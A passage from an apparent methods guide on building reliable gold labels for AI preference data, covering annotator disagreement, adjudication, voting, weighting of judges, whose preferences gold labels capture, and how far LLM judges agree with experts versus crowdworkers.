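Relabeling can't separate a misread instruction from a difference in weights or values, because a researcher who misreads an instruction will probably misread it again. People who remember their first answer will also look more consistent than they are. Standards can change too. In an early version of Ziegler and colleagues' project, labelers rated texts from 1 to 10, and their ratings drifted as they got used to the output of a changing model.

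### Asking for reasons

The reasons people give for their labels can separate some causes of disagreement that relabeling can't. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested a procedure for this on a different task, natural language inference. Annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or does neither.

Four annotators, one of them the paper's first author, labeled 500 items. They could give an item several labels, with a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The study counts a label as an error if everyone who gave it later rejected their own reason for it, and as legitimate variation if at least one of them accepted theirs.

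In one item, the premise says that a newspaper's price for preprinted inserts might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither" because the premise gives no maximum price. A third answered "false" because the premise gives the price in cents, and a fourth answered "true". In the second round, the third and fourth annotators rejected their own reasons, so both labels counted as errors. But two other annotators had accepted the reason for "false", so a vote among colleagues would have kept that label even though the annotator who gave it had withdrawn it.

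Annotators stood by 89% of their reasons, but 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) still had at least one label that counted as an error. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the labels that annotators had withdrawn were removed, and to 0.69 when only labels whose reasons had convinced most of the other annotators were kept. Much of this increase is an automatic result of filtering. But real variation remained, as items still had an average of 1.5 different labels after annotators had removed their own errors.

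The error rate probably doesn't apply to other data, because the researchers drew the items from a collection known for disagreement. Another person's reason may also have persuaded some annotators to change their minds, and the method counts that as an error too. The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours.

Later studies looked for structure in the disagreement, using the same data. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all four of their components. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted annotators' reasons into types and found that those who reasoned the same way mostly chose the same label, so most of the variation came from differences in reasoning.

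Researchers could use this procedure on a gold set. In the flea example, one researcher would write that A is wrong about Comfortis, and another that B omits the risk to the dogs. If one of them later rejected their own reason, the choice was probably a slip. If each accepted the other's reason but kept their choice, they weigh the criteria differently. If one said that the other's reason shouldn't count, they disagree about the rules or about values. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that judges record which guideline they applied, which would help with that last case. If two researchers cite different guidelines, the instructions need to resolve the conflict.

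### Applying a rule or giving one's own view

Whether a disagreement counts as an error depends on what the team asked annotators to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of request in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, the team asks people to apply one view, which the guidelines spell out, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. In descriptive annotation, the team asks people for their own view. Disagreement may then be what the team wanted to record, although it can still come from slips.

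Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by having 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They divided the annotators at random into three groups of 20:

| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
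| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply, but asking about "criteria" and giving a short definition did not. The third group disagreed about mostly the same posts as the first, which suggests its members fell back on their personal views. A team can therefore believe it is asking people to apply a rule when it is mostly collecting opinions.

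Some preference projects have asked annotators to apply the researchers' standards, and others have asked for annotators' own views. Coyne quotes the InstructGPT team as saying it was aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", with instructions that the researchers wrote. That aim is prescriptive, so the team had grounds to count a labeler's departures from its rules as errors. Anthropic's early project asked crowdworkers for their own views, so the 63% agreement between its researchers and crowdworkers doesn't imply a 37% error rate.

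Disagreement among researchers complicates the prescriptive case. If two researchers understand the instructions, stand by their reasons after a delay and still choose different summaries of the bride's post, the instructions don't determine which summary is better. A labeler who agrees with either researcher hasn't broken a rule. The team can count either choice as an error only after it adds a rule on how to weigh accuracy against coverage.

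## Making a better gold set by discussion, adjudication and voting

A team can avoid relying on one researcher's labels by having several researchers judge each comparison and combining their answers. The simplest way is to count votes. The researchers can also adjudicate, settling disagreements by discussion or letting another judge decide. Voting takes less work and keeps the judgments independent. Adjudication can correct a mistake that most of the judges made, but it can also replace a disagreement with the opinion of whoever argued hardest.

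### Adjudication step by step

Procedures vary, but a careful one for preference comparisons might go like this:

1. Two or three researchers label every comparison separately, without seeing each other's choices.
2. Each writes a sentence of explanation that names the instruction or passage behind the choice.
3. They discuss the comparisons on which they disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree. Without that sample, a mistake that everyone made would never come up.
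4. After the discussion, each researcher labels the comparison again in private, with the option of saying that it can't be settled.
5. If they are still split, a further judge labels the comparison, reads the others' reasons without names, and decides. The team can also leave the comparison out.
6. The researchers write down the rule that settled the case and check whether it changes any of their other labels.
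7. They keep the original labels next to the final one.
8. They label a fresh batch of comparisons separately and measure their agreement again.

For example, two researchers might disagree about the two summaries of the flea post. One chooses B because A wrongly says that fleas are becoming resistant to Comfortis. The other chooses A because B leaves out the risk to the dogs. When they discuss it, the second researcher points out that B also gets the drug wrong, since it says that nothing has worked. The first accepts this and switches to A. They record a rule that when both summaries misstate the same central fact, they choose the one that covers more of the post.

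The final label is A, but the original labels are still useful. If a labeler picks B, the team can see that a researcher also picked B, so that choice is a poor reason to fire the labeler. The team can also check whether one person's view nearly always prevails.

The discussions can also help with training. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), reading specialists' discussions of difficult images helped ten non-specialist eye-care professionals understand the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than feedback on their errors alone did.

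### Agreement after discussion

On the Reddit summaries, researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons, and 65% to 80% of the time otherwise. Stiennon and colleagues give the 95% figure in one sentence of an appendix and don't report how many comparisons it covers or whether the researchers recorded their choices before or after talking.

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, advise caution about this figure. They argue that people in groups want to conform, so judgments made after a discussion aren't necessarily better than those made before it. They cite the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's work from 1936. In his best-known experiment, people in a dark room estimated how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary, but their estimates drew closer together when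 they gave them aloud in a group.

How much discussion improves the labels depends on who gives way. Suppose two researchers discuss every disagreement until one gives in, and each is right 84% of the time, which is the estimate for the Reddit project if errors are independent. If the one with the right answer always wins, the final labels are 97% accurate. If the winner is effectively random, or is always the more senior of two equally accurate people, accuracy stays at 84%. Either way, the researchers end up agreeing on every label, so we can't tell from their agreement rate after discussion whether the labels improved.

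Fresh comparisons are more informative, because researchers who judge them alone can agree only if they already think alike. If independent agreement rose from 73% to 85%, a team could distinguish the increase from chance with fewer than 90 pairs before the discussions and the same number after. A rise to 80% would take about 280 pairs each time. Hagendorff and Fabi similarly recommend that a team refine its criteria and training until experts agree with each other at some threshold rate, and only then use the experts' labels as a baseline. They don't propose a figure for the threshold.

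Even high agreement on new comparisons shows only that the researchers have learned a common standard, which may be a bad one. Sherif's participants tended to stick to their group's estimate when he later tested them alone.

### Evidence from medicine

The most detailed evidence on adjudication comes from fields other than preference annotation. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, studied retinal photographs of people with diabetes. Doctors grade diabetic eye damage on a five-step scale, from none to the most severe. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed their disagreements face to face until all three agreed.

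The specialists agreed by consensus that 210 of the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade showed moderate or worse damage. Each specialist alone had identified between 74% and 82% of these cases. A majority vote of their separate grades identified 88%, and they found the remaining 25 cases only through discussion.

Adjudication changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, about 6% of them. It raised the grade 97 times and lowered it 16 times, which makes sense if the specialists' most common mistake was overlooking something. Some disputes were about dust spots and other flaws in the image that looked like damage. Others arose because some specialists, when checking for swelling near the center of the retina, had been counting fatty deposits in a wider area than the protocol allowed. The specialists had also drawn the boundaries between grades in different places, and many disagreements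 disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions.

However, the comparison favors adjudication because it treats the adjudicated grades as the truth. The specialists produced those grades themselves, and the study had no separate test of them. If a persuasive specialist had talked the others into a wrong grade, the study would have counted a correct vote as an error.

The study also shows how a team can limit the cost of adjudication. Krause and colleagues had about 1.67 million photographs for training a grading program, but adjudicated only 3,737 others, which they used to choose the program's settings. Preference teams could likewise adjudicate only a small gold set and use cheaper labels for training.

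Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) addressed part of the independence problem in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*. Six radiologists checked 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings, such as fractures and fluid in the lungs. They first worked alone, then settled disagreements through written discussion in two separate panels of three. The panels didn't confer with each other, so agreement between them couldn't come from one persuading the other.

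Majority votes were more reproducible than individual readings for all six findings, but discussion improved reproducibility further for only some of them. A preference team with six researchers could copy this design. If two panels reached different verdicts on a comparison after careful discussion, the gold label would depend on which panel the team asked.

### Which disagreements people can resolve

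Some disagreements remain after discussion. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 crowd workers for two tasks. One was to judge whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, and the other was to judge whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

Workers first labeled items alone. The software then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Members argued under pseudonyms in a text chat over two rounds. Each then privately chose a final label or marked the item "irresolvable". After some people dropped out, 206 groups had two members against one and 102 had one against one.

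Two smaller groups of workers served as controls. One group of 24 just looked at the items again, and another of 26 saw how others had voted but couldn't discuss it. On 25 sentences with known answers, only the workers who had a discussion became significantly more accurate. So the improvement probably came from the arguments rather than from a second look or seeing the votes. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of discussion, because the analysis left out any answer that a worker had changed to "irresolvable".

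Groups were less likely to reach agreement when members thought the item was subjective, the definition was vague or the text contained conflicting evidence. Many preference comparisons have these features. With the bride's two summaries, for example, the evidence conflicts because one is more accurate and the other captures more of the post. But disagreements about sarcasm were no harder to resolve overall than disagreements about people and places, even though they were more common at first.

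Schaekermann and colleagues also checked whether majorities simply pressured dissenters into giving in. Among 136 groups split two against one, the number that ended with the majority's original answer was not significantly different from the number that didn't. This is at best weak evidence against such pressure, because the groups that didn't end with the majority's answer include unresolved cases as well as cases in which the dissenter won. Groups whose members wrote similar amounts were less likely to agree, and when they did agree, they were less likely to be right. Advice about balanced discussion would suggest the opposite, but this result may be particular to these tasks.

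Longer discussions can greatly improve accuracy when a question has a right answer. *Cicero* (2018) let crowd workers argue over several turns and respond to each other's specific reasoning. Their accuracy on a difficult word-association game rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. A preference comparison may have no answer that a good argument can reveal, so discussion is unlikely to improve preference labels as much.

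Experts working from detailed rules also fail to agree on many cases. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) had 36 sleep technologists classify recordings of brain activity and other signals from twelve patients. Panels of three labeled each 30-second window as wakefulness or one of four kinds of sleep. The experts initially disagreed on 44% of the 10,349 windows. After three rounds of adjudication, they still disagreed on 37% of those, or 16% of all windows.

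The experts had to cite at least one of 36 written rules for each revised label, so the team could see where their reasoning differed. Disagreement about whether a feature such as slow waves was present in the signal best predicted that a case would stay unresolved. Panels whose members had different amounts of experience disagreed more at first and resolved fewer of their disagreements.

Before it built this system, the team tried meeting in person, but discussions sometimes favored the most dominant members or those who seemed most expert. Jokes about people's grading habits also distracted from the case. A video call had similar problems. The final system therefore hid names and credentials, and experts exchanged written reasons instead of talking.

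Anonymity reduces deference to senior colleagues, but it doesn't prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer you see. In the sleep study, experts took turns reviewing the disagreements, and each could see the earlier reviewers' labels and reasons. The last of the three could end a disagreement simply by agreeing with the other two. The study didn't measure how often this happened, and it had no known correct answers to compare against, so the increase in agreement doesn't show that the final labels were more accurate. A preference team can reduce the risk by having everyone finish their second labels before anyone sees the others' revisions.

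### What voting achieves

Voting needs no discussion, and it removes most errors if they are independent. When three researchers are each right 84% of the time, their majority vote is right on 0.84³ + 3 × 0.84² × 0.16 of comparisons, or about 93%. With five researchers, the figure is about 97%. A team can also keep only the comparisons everyone agrees on. The table shows the results under the independent-error and coin-flip models, both of which fit the Reddit researchers' 73% agreement.

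| Method | Independent errors: share kept | Independent errors: labels that are right | Coin flips: share kept | Coin flips: labels that are arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 100% | 84% | 100% | 54% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 93% | 100% | 54% |
| Majority of five | 100% | 97% | 100% | 54% |
| Unanimity of three | 60% | over 99% | 60% | 23% |
| Unanimity of five | 42% | over 99.9% | 49% | 7% |

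If researchers' errors are independent, using the majority vote of three researchers as the gold label makes a hiring test much fairer. In the earlier example with 50 comparisons, 65% of the good applicants and 11% of the weak ones pass when graded against one researcher's labels. With the majority labels and a pass mark of 40, about 86% of the good applicants and 12% of the weak ones pass.

A majority vote among three researchers needs a third judgment only when the first two disagree, because otherwise the third can't change the result. If the first two agree on 73% of comparisons, 100 comparisons take about 227 judgments instead of 300.

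Voting can't remove mistakes that the researchers share. In the earlier example, every researcher wrongly prefers the padded response on the same fifth of comparisons. A majority vote of three would then be right on only about 70% of all comparisons. If the gold set kept only the comparisons on which all three agreed, about 35% of its labels would be wrong, while the independent-error model predicts fewer than 1%.

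### Why the share kept reveals so little

For three researchers, the share kept is 60% under both models. When three people split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the share of unanimous comparisons follows directly from the agreement rate:

share unanimous = 1 − 1.5 × (1 − agreement rate)

But fewer than 1% of the labels in one resulting gold set are wrong, while nearly a quarter of those in the other are arbitrary, because three coins land the same way a quarter of the time. A labeler who disagreed with one of the arbitrary labels would lose a point for no reason.

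The discarded comparisons can help a team tell which situation it is in. If a fourth researcher labels them, that person should side with the earlier majority about 73% of the time under independent errors and 50% of the time under coin flips. Fifty discarded comparisons would usually be enough to see the difference. (A team that already has five votes per comparison can instead look at how many are unanimous, since the two models predict 42% and 49%, but that gap is small and takes a few hundred comparisons to detect.)

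### Giving better judges more weight

A simple vote counts every judge equally. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates how accurate each judge is without an answer key and gives more accurate judges more weight. For comparisons with two options, a simple version works like this:

1. Treat the majority vote as a provisional key.
2. Score each judge against it.
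3. Use those scores to calculate the probability that each answer is right. A judge who is 75% accurate counts as odds of 3 to 1 for the chosen response, and a judge who is 95% accurate counts as 19 to 1.
4. Score the judges again, using these probabilities in place of the provisional key, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Take an invented case in which three researchers label the same 400 comparisons:

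| Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 215 |
| Ana disagrees with the other two | 35 |
| Ben disagrees with the other two | 75 |
| Cara disagrees with the other two | 75 |

Ana agrees with the majority vote 91% of the time, and Ben and Cara each agree with it 81% of the time. If we treat these rates as accuracy, Ana has a 36% chance of being right when Ben and Cara both disagree with her. The method therefore gives Ana partial credit for those 35 comparisons and lowers the scores of the other two.

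After many repetitions, the accuracy estimates settle at 95% for Ana and 75% each for Ben and Cara. Ana's vote therefore counts as 19 to 1. Ben's and Cara's votes count as 3 to 1 each, which multiply to 9 to 1 when they agree. When Ana disagrees with both, the odds are 19 to 9 that Ana is right, or about 68%, so Ana outvotes them.

Ben and Cara agree with each other on only 62.5% of comparisons, but each agrees with Ana on 72.5%. If their errors are independent, the best explanation is that Ana is more accurate than either of them.

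This reasoning fails when judges share mistakes. If two of three researchers overrate formal prose, they will agree unusually often, and the method will give both extra weight. It then favors the people closest to the group's common taste, who may not be the most accurate. The method also needs many shared comparisons. With only 50, the agreement rate between Ben and Cara would have a standard error of about 7 points, and the weights would depend heavily on chance. The method is therefore better suited to large sets of overlapping labels from many annotators than to a small gold set made by three researchers.

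### What unanimous gold sets leave out

A team that keeps only unanimous comparisons usually gets more reliable labels but loses many of the comparisons that distinguish good labelers from mediocre ones. Suppose researchers are right 95% of the time on the easy half of a dataset and 67% of the time on the hard half. Two researchers would then agree on 73% of comparisons, and three would be unanimous on 60%. Hard comparisons make up half of the original data but would make up only 28% of the unanimous set.

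Now suppose two labelers are each right on 95% of the easy comparisons, but the first is right on 80% of the hard ones and the second on only 55%. Against an error-free key for the whole dataset, they would score 87.5% and 75%. On the unanimous set, they would score about 89% and 83%, so both would look good even though the second is barely better than guessing on the hard half of the dataset.

Keeping every comparison and using the majority vote wouldn't be much better at telling the two labelers apart in this example. Their scores would be about 6 points apart, almost the same as on the unanimous set, because the majority is right on only 75% of the hard comparisons. To tell them apart properly, the team would need more accurate labels for the hard comparisons, which is the best argument for discussing those comparisons.

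In OpenAI's 2019 project, Scale AI used a gold set of questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed. It mixed these questions into freelancers' ordinary work and removed freelancers who did badly on them, which let it monitor freelancers quickly without waiting for the researchers. At first, nobody could tell the test questions from real ones. But the test questions all used responses from the original language model, so they became recognizable as training changed the model's writing.

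Trusted labelers could also have agreed because they shared a bias. If they preferred copied summaries, as the other labelers did, then labelers with that preference would have scored better against the gold set. The published figures can't show whether this happened, but the labelers who passed these tests still agreed with the researchers on only 38% of the summary questions.

*BenchPreS* tests a much clearer question: whether a user's stored preference, such as a taste for jokes, suits a message that a model is writing on the user's behalf. The three annotators, all authors on the paper, were unanimous on 94.3% of items and removed the other 5.7%. Before the removal, any two of them agreed about 96% of the time.

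That high rate is for situations the team had already selected for being clear. It had cut an initial list of 49 to 39 by removing those in which people might reasonably differ. For example, it removed negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner, where a joke might be fine or disastrous depending on the relationship. Items removed later included unusual formatting styles that some annotators found readable and others found too informal.

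The selection makes the results easy to interpret. When a model signs a message to an insurance agent as "Rambo" because the user likes that nickname, few people would dispute the mistake. But a good score doesn't show that a model, or a labeler, could handle the message to the ex-partner. *BenchPreS* lists informal and socially delicate messages among its limitations.

### Choosing a method

The best method depends on why the researchers disagree. *Judgment Sieve* (2023), a study of how to reduce uncertainty in group judgments, uses discussion for items on which people disagree and extra context for items that are ambiguous.

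A vote is usually enough to correct careless mistakes, and a third researcher needs to judge only the comparisons on which the first two disagree. Discussion is worth the extra time when one person may have noticed something the others missed, such as a false claim in an otherwise polished answer, because a majority vote can then discard the only correct label.

If the disagreement comes from an unclear instruction, researchers should discuss examples and write a rule before they label the rest of the gold set. Labelers can learn the rule, and it applies to every comparison that raises the same question. Voting on each comparison separately could give inconsistent answers to that question.

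Researchers who still disagree after hearing each other's reasons may want different things. Another judge can choose between their labels, but that choice sets a policy rather than establishing which label is correct.

Unanimous comparisons work well for catching people who aren't reading the responses, since a careful labeler should get nearly all of them right. To estimate the quality of a whole dataset, though, a team needs a random sample that includes hard comparisons, with labels decided by vote or adjudication. The team can report scores on unanimous and disputed comparisons separately, so that the average doesn't hide a labeler's weakness on hard cases.

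The first round of independent labels will probably take the most time. If each judgment takes ten minutes, as on WebGPT, two researchers need about 33 hours in total to label 100 comparisons. At 73% agreement, they will disagree on about 27. Having a third researcher vote on those would take 4.5 hours. If the original two discussed each one for 15 minutes instead, it would take 13.5 hours of their combined time, but they could use what they learned to write clearer instructions.

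## Whose judgment the gold label records

When three researchers vote on every comparison, they can produce a very consistent gold set that records only what those three people like. Their agreement makes the labels reliable, but the labels' validity depends on whose judgment they are supposed to capture.

SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, contains an extreme example. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared the two groups' average ratings. Each group was internally consistent. For coherence, the average rating had a reliability of 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. But the correlation between the two groups' averages was 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the quality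 rated. Spearman's correction for random error raises it to 0.09 at most, so inconsistency within the groups can't explain the disagreement between them.

The crowdworkers' ratings varied from article to article more than chance would predict, so they did track something. But which of the 16 systems had written a summary explained only about 1% of the variation in their ratings, no more than expected by chance, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. A team would have learned almost nothing from these crowdworkers about which system writes the best summaries, however well they agreed with each other.

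This doesn't prove that the experts were right. They rated in two rounds and could see each other's first-round scores during the second. Their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers rated only once and worked alone, so Narayanan couldn't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the two-round procedure.

### The case for researchers

Researchers have a good claim to set the standard when a project's aim is one an outsider wouldn't guess. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether chatbots support people's ability to direct their own lives. In one test, a statistics student asks why a measure of fit keeps falling as more variables go into a regression, and wants help working it out without a direct explanation. Under the scoring guide, a response starts at 10 points and loses 7 if it gives the full solution. Someone who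 skimmed the request might well prefer the response with the clearest solution.

Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 responses, with about five ratings per response. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.32 between one crowdworker and the average of the others, and 0.58 between OpenAI's model o3 and the crowdworkers' average. When the researchers read cases on which o3 and the crowdworkers disagreed, they tended to side with o3. They suggest that the crowdworkers may have known too little about the subject or spent too little time. The researchers' judgment isn't independent evidence, because they wrote the scoring guide. But as its designers, they are in the best position to judge whether a response does what they intended.

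Researchers can also change what they want during a project. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when they collected training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user asked for something harmful, a labeler who followed instructions might choose the response that complied during training data collection and the one that refused during the final evaluation. The researchers decided which priority came first, and a labeler couldn't have worked that out from the responses.

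Accountability also gives a company good reason to want the final say on what counts as better. If its chatbot gives dangerous advice, people will blame the company and not the freelancer who ranked two responses.

### The case against

Having the authority to set a standard doesn't make a team good at predicting what other people want. A research team is small, its members often have similar training, and they may use a model quite differently from the public. Ouyang and colleagues are open about this. They describe several groups whose preferences shaped InstructGPT:

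- About 40 labelers, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, whom the team had chosen partly for agreeing with researchers.
- The researchers themselves, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases.
- OpenAI's customers, who wrote most of the prompts. For most of the project they came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees, so they leaned toward the company's own networks.

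Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that any of these groups is "the right source of preferences", and they point out that no model can satisfy everyone at once. They also question whether a model should follow the average labeler. They suggest that if a text mainly affects a minority group, the judgments of labelers from that group may deserve more weight.

Labelers and researchers also have to guess what the user meant. An InstructGPT labeler saw a prompt without knowing where the response would appear, and a researcher who labels the same prompt has no more information. Even researchers who agree unanimously on a gold label could misunderstand what the user was asking for.

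One experiment suggests that InstructGPT depended little on the quirks of individual labelers. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. The models predicted the choices of labelers in those four groups 72.4% of the time, and of labelers in the fifth 69.6% of the time. But the team had recruited all five groups in the same way, so the experiment can't show how well the models would have predicted the choices of people recruited differently.

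Kraus and Kroll argue that users should be the standard when users have to accept the result. Their example is a filter that keeps inappropriate questions away from a company's chatbot. Two candidate filters disagreed on about 1,000 of 7,795 questions. Kraus and Kroll took 50 questions that only the stricter filter had blocked and asked 80 people, recruited to resemble the chatbot's users, whether each question called for an opinion or a value judgment. Most answers were yes, so Kraus and Kroll recommended the stricter filter.

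Chance-corrected agreement among the participants was only 0.21. But each question received about 16 answers, and the average of that many answers has a reliability of roughly 0.8. So low agreement between individuals is no reason to prefer a few like-minded researchers if a team can afford enough users. The study's weak point is what participants were asked, because people may agree that a question calls for an opinion and still want the chatbot to answer it.

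### The same comparisons, two groups of judges

Jha measured how much a gold label depends on who provides it by comparing labels from MT-Bench's authors with labels from the experts they had recruited. Jha also used MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs.

| | MT-Bench | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Authors and recruited experts | Experts and crowdworkers |
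| Comparisons on which both groups were internally unanimous | 246 | 2,885 |
| Groups gave different majority labels | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Groups named opposite winners | 8.5% | 9.2% |

The restriction to unanimous comparisons avoids the need to break ties. The two experts on a MultiPref comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time, leaving no majority. Without the restriction, the result depends on an arbitrary rule for breaking these ties. Under the rules that Jha tried, the share of all MultiPref comparisons with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%.

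Jha calls the 9.2% a floor because people are more likely to be unanimous when a comparison is easy. On the comparisons left out, the responses are probably closer in quality, so a small difference between the groups' tastes could give them opposite majorities. If so, the reversal rate would be higher with enough judges per group to establish a majority on every comparison. The 2.5% is consistent with this because it comes from counting every split as a tie, which means dividing the same 265 or so reversals by all 10,461 comparisons.

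However, the reversals don't prove that the groups have different tastes. Suppose all four judges come from a single group in which any two people agree on 73% of comparisons, as the Reddit researchers did. If we split the judges into two pairs and keep only the comparisons on which each pair is unanimous, the pairs will still pick opposite winners about 7% of the time if errors are independent, or 11% if the disagreements are coin flips. The observed reversal rates of 8.5% and 9.2% are in the same range. Telling taste from chance would require comparing experts with other experts, and MultiPref has only two experts for each comparison. The reversal rates are better evidence that a small group's gold label can depend on who happened to be in the group.

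### Effects on model rankings

When Jha ranked six models by each group's labels, experts and crowdworkers produced the same order on both datasets. Many of their disagreements cancel out in a ranking, because a model that experts favor on some comparisons and crowdworkers favor on others gets nearly the same overall win rate from both groups.

Replacing the experts' labels with the crowdworkers' changed win rates on MultiPref slightly, by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. With about 3,500 comparisons per model, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the groups probably differ somewhat in taste.

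Two neighboring models swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between their win rates. The change in that gap has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. In Jha's ranking, most neighbors were at least 2.5 points apart, but one pair was 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed places 28% of the time. The identical rankings were therefore the most likely result, but far from guaranteed.

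Longer rankings have smaller gaps. If ten models are spread evenly over the same range of win rates, neighbors are about 2.2 points apart, and each neighboring pair has a 19.9% chance of swapping. The probability that none of the nine pairs swaps is roughly

(1 − 0.199)⁹ ≈ 0.14

So the probability that at least one model moves is 0.86, and for twenty models it is 0.9997. The calculation assumes that shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with six models. The criterion is also easy to meet, because a single swap counts even if the two models were almost tied.

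A larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), found bigger changes. In it, 23,404 people in the US and UK each talked to two anonymous models at once and picked the better one. Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. The difference was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

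Participants chose their own topics, so age groups may have ranked the models differently partly because they asked about different things. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), one model fell 16 places when the ranking included only prompts about political or historical disputes. In the study by Petrova and two colleagues at Prolific, a company that recruits study participants, many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to tell apart, so their exact ranks are unstable. Still, a team of researchers in their twenties and thirties could easily agree on a favorite that older users would rank lower.

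A stable ranking is also weak evidence that individual labels are reliable. Jha points out that reward models learn from each comparison separately, so reversals that cancel out in a win rate could still affect training. Jha didn't test this on a reward model but did test another use of individual labels, checking an AI judge.

### Which humans does an AI judge agree with?

Many teams now use a language model to compare responses and justify this by how often the model agrees with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* helped establish the practice by concluding that GPT-4 agreed with humans as often as humans agreed with each other (85% against 81%, excluding ties).

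That conclusion depends on which humans the team asks. Jha ran three openly available models on a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, and all three agreed more with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts':

| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
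| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

A developer could therefore report a higher "agreement with humans" for the same judge just by hiring crowdworkers. Jha first suspected that random error in the labels explained the difference. If so, the most consistent judge should have shown the largest gap, but it showed the smallest, so Jha withdrew the explanation. These models may instead have learned from crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha couldn't check this without knowing what data their developers had used.

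The table leaves out comparisons on which a judge reversed its verdict when the responses swapped places. The judges did this on 24% to 45% of comparisons. Changing only one judge's required answer format altered its verdict on more than half of 500 comparisons. Both effects are much larger than the difference between experts and crowdworkers, so anyone reporting an agreement rate also needs to give the exact procedure.

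AI judges sometimes agree more with experts than with crowdworkers. On the SummEval summaries, Narayanan found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Increasing the model size 64-fold, to 32 billion parameters, raised the correlation with experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with crowdworkers stayed near zero. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two other models also agreed more with experts than with crowdworkers on coherence, consistency and relevance, though not on fluency.

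On the political science texts that Nakamura and colleagues labeled, AI models had an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.33 with the researchers, compared with 0.20 for crowdworkers. The models came closer to the researchers than crowdworkers did in 11 of the 14 studies. So a high score against researchers' gold labels may be good evidence that a judge can apply the researchers' standard to new texts, but it can't show that users would agree with the judge.

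### How divided labels can flatter a judge

Even with a well-chosen group of people, disagreement among them can make an AI judge look better than it is. On the comparisons where two researchers disagree, even a coin toss matches the researchers better than they match each other, because it agrees with each of them half of the time and they by definition never agree.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, showed that this happens with real data. One of their datasets, MNLI, has five human labels per item for whether one sentence follows from another. They compared chance-corrected agreement among the people with agreement between the people's majority label and Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model:

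| MNLI items | Among humans | Model and human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agreed (16% of items) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model seems to match people slightly better than they match each other, but only because it does far better than they do on the items that divided them most. On the items with the clearest answers, it falls well short of the human majority. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for items people agreed on and items they didn't.

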